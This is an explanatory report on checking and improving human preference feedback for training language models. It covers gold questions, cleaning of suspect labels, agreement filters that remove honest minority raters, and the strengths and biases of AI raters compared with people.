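In its 2025 work on "collective alignment", OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to prompts on which values might differ, and to explain their choices. Their choices mostly agreed with the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI used the disagreements to draft possible changes to the rules and adopted some of them. The public's answers therefore affected the rules, but OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which changes to accept.

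Neither sample could represent all users. Anthropic asked only Americans, and a sample of about 1,000 people from around the world includes very few from most countries. A larger sample would make the results more precise, but it wouldn't settle how much weight to give a small group's views when a rule affects that group more than anyone else.

People may also reward something other than what they ask for. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants mostly rated factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness as very important, but they disagreed about whether an AI should reflect their own values. These ratings were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have caused part of the mismatch.

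People's stated preferences and their ratings can both mislead. Someone may ask for an honest chatbot but rate a flattering one highly, or support a strict safety rule until it blocks a reasonable request. Before adopting a rule, a developer could show people several answers that follow it and several that don't, then ask whether they still want the rule.

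## Which checks improve human feedback, and can AI raters replace it?

Checks on human feedback work best when one answer is clearly right. They can expose raters who click at random or miss plain errors, but often can't distinguish a careless rater from a careful one with unusual tastes. AI raters cost much less, and on some tasks they agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. So far, they seem to work better when used with human raters than as a replacement for them.

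*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives two reasons why preference raters are hard to check. A choice between two letters of apology usually has no correct answer, unlike the label for a photograph of a cat. Developers also can't judge a rater by the finished model, because it reflects many people's work and the results arrive late. They therefore rely on indirect checks before, during and after the rating.

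### Entry tests and hidden questions

An entry test, like the one OpenAI gave InstructGPT's contractors, catches people who lack the skill or haven't read the instructions. It misses people who take care on the test and then rush the paid work. To catch them, developers mix the ordinary tasks with "gold" questions, whose answers they already know. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) used both checks, with a test at the start and two gold recordings in every set of tasks.

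Attention checks are cheaper. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) gives the example "What is the third word on this page?" These questions catch raters who aren't reading at all, but they look nothing like the real task, so a rater can pass them and still do the task badly.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of question in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They asked 90 workers on Prolific to pick the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Workers' choices on two of the pairs determined whether they earned a bonus worth half the basic pay. For 45 workers these two pairs looked like the others, while for the rest they included an instruction to pick a particular answer.

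| Type of question | Accuracy on other pairs, workers who passed | Accuracy on other pairs, workers who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden gold question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Open instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The hidden questions separated good work from bad by 11 points, compared with 7 for the open instruction. There were so few workers, with only seven other pairs each, that chance could explain the 4-point difference. All the pairs had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show how gold questions perform on matters of taste.

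A gold question needs an almost certain answer. If careful people split evenly on it, the developer can't distinguish a thoughtful choice from a random one. To find suitable questions, Liu, Cai and colleagues selected the pairs on which a reward model was most confident. In most of the six collections they tried, the model's choice matched the existing label for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. These questions are probably easy, though, so a rater who passes them may still miss a false citation.

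Raters may also learn to recognise a small set of gold questions, so the researchers recommend using a few dozen to a hundred. Even that many won't make raters do their best, because someone who knows the pass mark can reduce their effort until they only just reach it. In the paper's theory, the randomness in who earns the bonus then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, so increasing n from 25 to 100 would reduce it by a factor of about 2.4. If raters' effort stayed the same, the randomness would shrink exponentially.

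### More raters, written reasons and second looks

Having several people judge each item catches mistakes that raters make independently, but not errors that most of them share. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) cites advice to use at least 12 to 15 raters per item for a statistically significant majority. Few developers could afford that many raters for every training pair, though they might for a small test set.

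Written reasons can show that a rater misread the task, and they let someone with an unusual taste defend it. For its Community Alignment collection, Meta gave every rater ten practice tasks and reviewed their reasons and their results on attention tests. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in this phase. Reasons were later audited for copying and suspected AI writing. Zhang and colleagues report that Meta removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. Meta used the checks together, so we can't tell how much the written reasons contributed. Some raters may also have a chatbot write their reasons.

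A second, more experienced rater catches mistakes that the first one missed, if the reviewer has the means to find them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much those means matter. At the AI company Skywork, they had people re-examine comparisons from public collections, then trained reward models on the results. The table shows the models' average score on standard tests.

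| What the reviewers could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| No review | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, chatbots and other tools | 74.2 |

Reviewers with tools had to look up facts and have a chatbot run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. Their reviews raised the score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for reviewers who only read the answers. Each group reviewed different comparisons, which alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points, so only reading the answers may not have helped. A developer who can pay for a second review should probably spend part of the money on time and tools for checking facts.

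### Removing suspect labels

Developers can also clean feedback data after the raters have finished. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four public datasets, some labeled by people and some by AI. They trained the same small model, Llama 3 8B, on the original and cleaned versions, then used a separate reward model to score the resulting models' answers.

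The best method overall used a committee of six reward models. If more than half of them scored the rejected answer above the preferred one, the researchers either removed the comparison or swapped its label. They also tried using a single AI judge, GPT-4o, to decide which comparisons to remove.

| Collection | No cleaning | Committee, remove | Committee, swap | GPT-4o, remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
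| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.19 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.93 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.66 |

Removing the flagged comparisons worked better than swapping their labels on all four collections. Yeh and Li read 50 of the comparisons that the committee had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Swapping the label can't fix a poor prompt, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

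Skywork had better results from reversing labels. Its reward model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6 when the team added discarded comparisons with their labels reversed. The results may differ because Skywork used human-checked labels to help choose which comparisons to reverse, or because it tested a reward model instead of a chat model.

Yeh and Li suggest that removing 20% to 30% of the data is best, but not all of their results support this. One method did best on PKU-SafeRLHF when it removed only 10%, and another lowered the average score on UltraFeedback at every rate they tried. They also couldn't count how many good labels each method removed, since nobody knows the true preferences. If the committee and the reward model that scored the results both favor the majority's choices, removing everyone else's could look like an improvement.

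#### Matching pairs for length and style

Some developers filter the answer pairs, as Meta did when it dropped pairs whose answers differed too much in length or emojis. If two answers are equally long, length can't explain the rater's choice, so the reward model has to learn from something else. But pairs of equal length also don't teach it to ignore length. To correct an existing bias towards long answers, a developer needs pairs in which the longer answer is worse.

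RM-Bench, a test of reward models, includes such cases. According to Liu, Zeng and colleagues, INF-ORM, an earlier reward model with 70 billion parameters, picked the right answer 92% of the time when style favoured it and 54% when style favoured the wrong one. Skywork's much smaller model scored 97% and 87%, so selecting data carefully can greatly reduce the problem. Neither approach helps with a feature nobody thought to check, such as a confident tone.

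### How a 75% cutoff removes honest raters

Many of these checks reward raters for agreeing with the developer's answers or with each other, so they don't separate spammers, people who make occasional mistakes, and people who read an item differently. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) distinguishes these groups and recommends filtering out only the first two.

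Suppose a developer gives 1,000 applicants a test with 20 comparisons and passes anyone who agrees with its staff on at least 15. Twelve comparisons have a clearly correct answer. The other eight are matters of taste, such as whether a blunt or a gentle reply is better, and the answer key reflects the staff's preferences.

| Applicants | Matches on clear items | Matches on taste | Chance of passing | Number who pass |
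|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 careful people who share the staff's taste | 95% | 80% | 99% | 493 |
| 100 less careful people who share it | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80 |
| 300 careful people with the opposite taste | 95% | 20% | 13% | 39 |
| 100 people who click at random | 50% | 50% | 2% | 2 |

The test removes nearly all the random clickers, but it also cuts the share of people with the opposite taste from 30% of applicants to 6% of those hired. A less careful rater who shares the staff's taste is six times as likely to pass as a careful one who doesn't. The raters hired will then agree with one another more often, and the developer may take this as proof that the test improved quality.

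Scoring only the 12 clear items would solve the problem in this example. With a pass mark of 10 out of 12, 98% of careful people would pass whatever their taste, compared with 56% of less careful people and 2% of people who click at random.

#### Evidence from real raters

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three standard filters on two sets of ratings in which other checks had already identified the spammers. One was the full DICES collection of chatbot safety ratings, including those from raters its team had removed for careless work. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of whom were spammers.

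On the survey, none of the filters classified people more accurately than assuming that everyone was honest. Removing more than about 5% of raters with any of the filters moved the average ratings further from those of the honest raters. A developer that knew 19% of its workers were spammers, and used one of these filters to remove the lowest-scoring 19%, would therefore have distorted its data.

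The filters failed partly because most spammers' ratings looked like everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to repeat one answer, while many filters are designed to catch random answers. If "no" is the most common answer, someone who always clicks "no" will often agree with other people and may score higher than an honest dissenter. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets but found only these two with the necessary information, so the 5% limit is a rough guide.

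A common rule for cleaning preference data has the same fault. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes using three raters per pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. A two-to-one split is only 67% agreement, so a single dissenting vote removes the pair.

Clearer instructions can raise agreement among raters, as OpenAI's moderation team found. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) therefore goes too far when it argues that high agreement scores require developers to eliminate divergent raters or labels. But outsiders who see only a high score can't tell whether the developer clarified the instructions or removed the disagreement.

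#### Safer tests

Some earlier projects found ways to make these tests fairer. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) describes a collection of tweets whose creators dropped workers with less than 70% accuracy on gold items. They took those items from tweets that had produced perfect agreement, so the test was less likely to include matters of taste. For *ARBEE* (2018), a collection of video clips labelled for emotion, researchers accepted a range of answers to each gold item and rejected contradictory ratings, such as "happiness" with a low score for pleasantness. A rater can disagree with everyone else and still pass the check for contradictions. The wide ranges weakened the gold test, and the researchers found that it missed many poor raters.

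*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical method that looks for consistent disagreement between groups of raters and doesn't treat it as error. In simulations, its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence and were about as accurate for minority raters as for majority raters. It was still worse at recovering the minority's labels than the majority's.

### How AI raters work

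A developer can have a language model rate answers by giving it a written principle, such as "prefer the answer that is less likely to help someone commit a crime", along with a prompt and two answers. The AI rater writes a short explanation and then chooses one of the answers or a tie. The developer can repeat the question with the answers in the opposite order and discard the choice if it changes. The remaining choices go into training in the same form as human comparisons.

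Under a widely used set of judging instructions, reprinted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an AI rater must be objective and ignore the answers' length and position, but it is not guaranteed to manage this. With a rubric, the rater instead decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

Developers can use AI labels for some judgments and human labels for others. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes how the 2022 system with a "constitution" combined AI labels for harmlessness with human labels for helpfulness.

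People audit an AI rater by labelling a random sample of the same comparisons without seeing its choices. The audit should also measure which kinds of answers the AI rater favours when it disagrees with people, because the agreement rate doesn't show this. Suppose they disagree on 150 of 1,000 comparisons, which is an agreement rate of 85%. If the AI rater chose the longer answer in 75 of those 150, it favoured long answers no more than people did. If it chose the longer answer in 140, it did so 130 more times than people did.

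*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines this kind of bias as any difference between two probabilities:

P_AI(A beats B | x) ≠ P_human(A beats B | x)

Here x is the prompt. One side is the chance that an AI rater prefers answer A, and the other is the chance that a human rater does. Collecting more AI labels doesn't reduce the difference between these two chances, and the developer needs some human labels to detect it.

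### How do AI labels compare with people's?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that a human comparison costs $2 to $5, that one from an AI judge costs about a tenth as much, and that AI judges agree with people 85% to 90% of the time. These figures are rules of thumb rather than measurements. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost $200,000 to $500,000 from people and $20,000 to $50,000 from an AI.

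Measured agreement between AI and human labels is often lower. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared several models' labels with human ones. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 405B, which either scored each answer separately or compared two answers and picked one.

| Task | Agreement when scoring separately | Agreement when picking one |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 72.8% |
| Helpfulness | 74.3% | 68.1% |
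| Harmlessness | 81.6% | 60.3% |

For summaries, 79% is close to the 73% to 77% agreement between people in OpenAI's earlier work. The lower figures may partly reflect a tendency to pick an answer by its position. The researchers tested both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%. A developer can gain a lot of accuracy just by changing how it asks the question.

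Agreement doesn't show whether the labels improve a model, so Skywork also compared the resulting reward models. Using AI judges alone to filter comparisons raised the average score by only 0.1 points, while using people raised it by 2.3. When the AI judges were first given similar comparisons that people had labelled, the score was 0.9 points higher than when they judged without those examples.

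That result favours people, but Skywork's human raters could consult chatbots, so it didn't compare people working alone with AI working alone. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also suggest that their AI judges may have been too weak. Much stronger models have appeared since 2025, and the gap may now be smaller. Adding more labels didn't make up for poor quality, since training on 12 million additional unfiltered comparisons didn't improve on the starting model.

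Expert opinions are especially hard to imitate. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained reward models on scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses. The best model correctly predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would prefer in about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors probably occur because scientists disagree with one another, so a better model might not be much more accurate.

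### Do AI raters have the same faults as the models they train?

AI raters learn from human writing and often from human feedback, so they can inherit people's biases. One advantage of using them is that a written principle is easier to inspect and change than the habits of a thousand contractors, although the AI rater's interpretation of that principle is not.

A developer might try to preserve different views by training an AI to imitate individual raters. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that such models are most accurate for people who agree with others. More ratings from a person didn't significantly improve predictions for that person. The study shows only a correlation, but it suggests that replacing a mixed pool of people with imitations would again weaken unpopular opinions.

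An AI rater may also prefer answers that resemble its own writing. To reduce this bias, developers can hide which model wrote each answer and use judges from several companies. Skywork combined the verdicts of several models for this reason. In Yeh and Li's experiment, the committee produced better results than GPT-4o alone on all four collections. A committee is less useful if its members learned the same style from similar data.

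Errors that the AI rater shares with the model being trained are the hardest to fix, because the rater approves the mistakes it is supposed to correct. In tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash showed this weakness when it judged repairs that it couldn't have made without help.

A stronger AI judge helps up to a point. When only one of two answers by the small model Qwen3-8B had fixed a planted error, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the fixed one 81% of the time. For answers by Gemini 3 Flash, it did so only 55% of the time. The errors in the second set were probably harder, since Gemini 3 Flash had failed to fix them by itself, and the two Gemini models may also tend to miss the same errors. A developer can also let the AI rater look up facts or run code, so that its verdict doesn't depend only on what it learned in training.

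### When people and AI judge together

The clearest evidence that combining human and AI ratings can improve accuracy comes from fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found that combining the two according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than relying on either alone.

People and an AI rater can be more accurate together than either is alone if people judge only the claims that the AI is unsure about. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI rater is confident about 70% of claims and right about 90% of those, but right about only 60% of the rest. A person is right about 80% of both kinds. The AI alone gets 81% right, and the person alone gets 80%. If the person judges only the claims that the AI is unsure about, the total is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80%, or 87%. The gain depends on people and AI finding different claims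 difficult. If people were right about only 65% of the claims that the AI was unsure about, the total would be 82.5%, only 1.5 percentage points better than the AI alone.

AI can also help people while they judge. Jain and colleagues found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts, but people relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Skywork's reviewers did best with search engines and other tools, which is consistent with this, though the team didn't test search and chatbots separately.

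People's labels can also show developers where to use AI. After each round of training, Skywork tested its reward model on comparisons that people had checked. It then collected up to k similar comparisons for AI judges to label:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

Here p is the probability that the reward model gave to the answer people preferred. If p was 0.4, the reward model had scored the wrong answer higher, and the team collected eight more comparisons. If p was 0.6, the team collected four more, and if it was 0.9, one more. The team used a modest number of human labels to direct about a million comparisons towards the reward model's weak points.

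There is much less evidence that combining people and AI helps with matters of taste. If a rater dislikes a joke that the AI rates highly, no search result can settle the disagreement, and seeing the AI's rating may only make the rater conform. For such questions, it is probably safer to collect people's choices before showing them any AI ratings.

Sending only uncertain cases to people also leaves the AI rater's confident mistakes uncorrected. In the fact-checking example, the rater is confident but wrong about 7% of all claims. A developer can estimate that figure by having people check a random sample of the confident verdicts.
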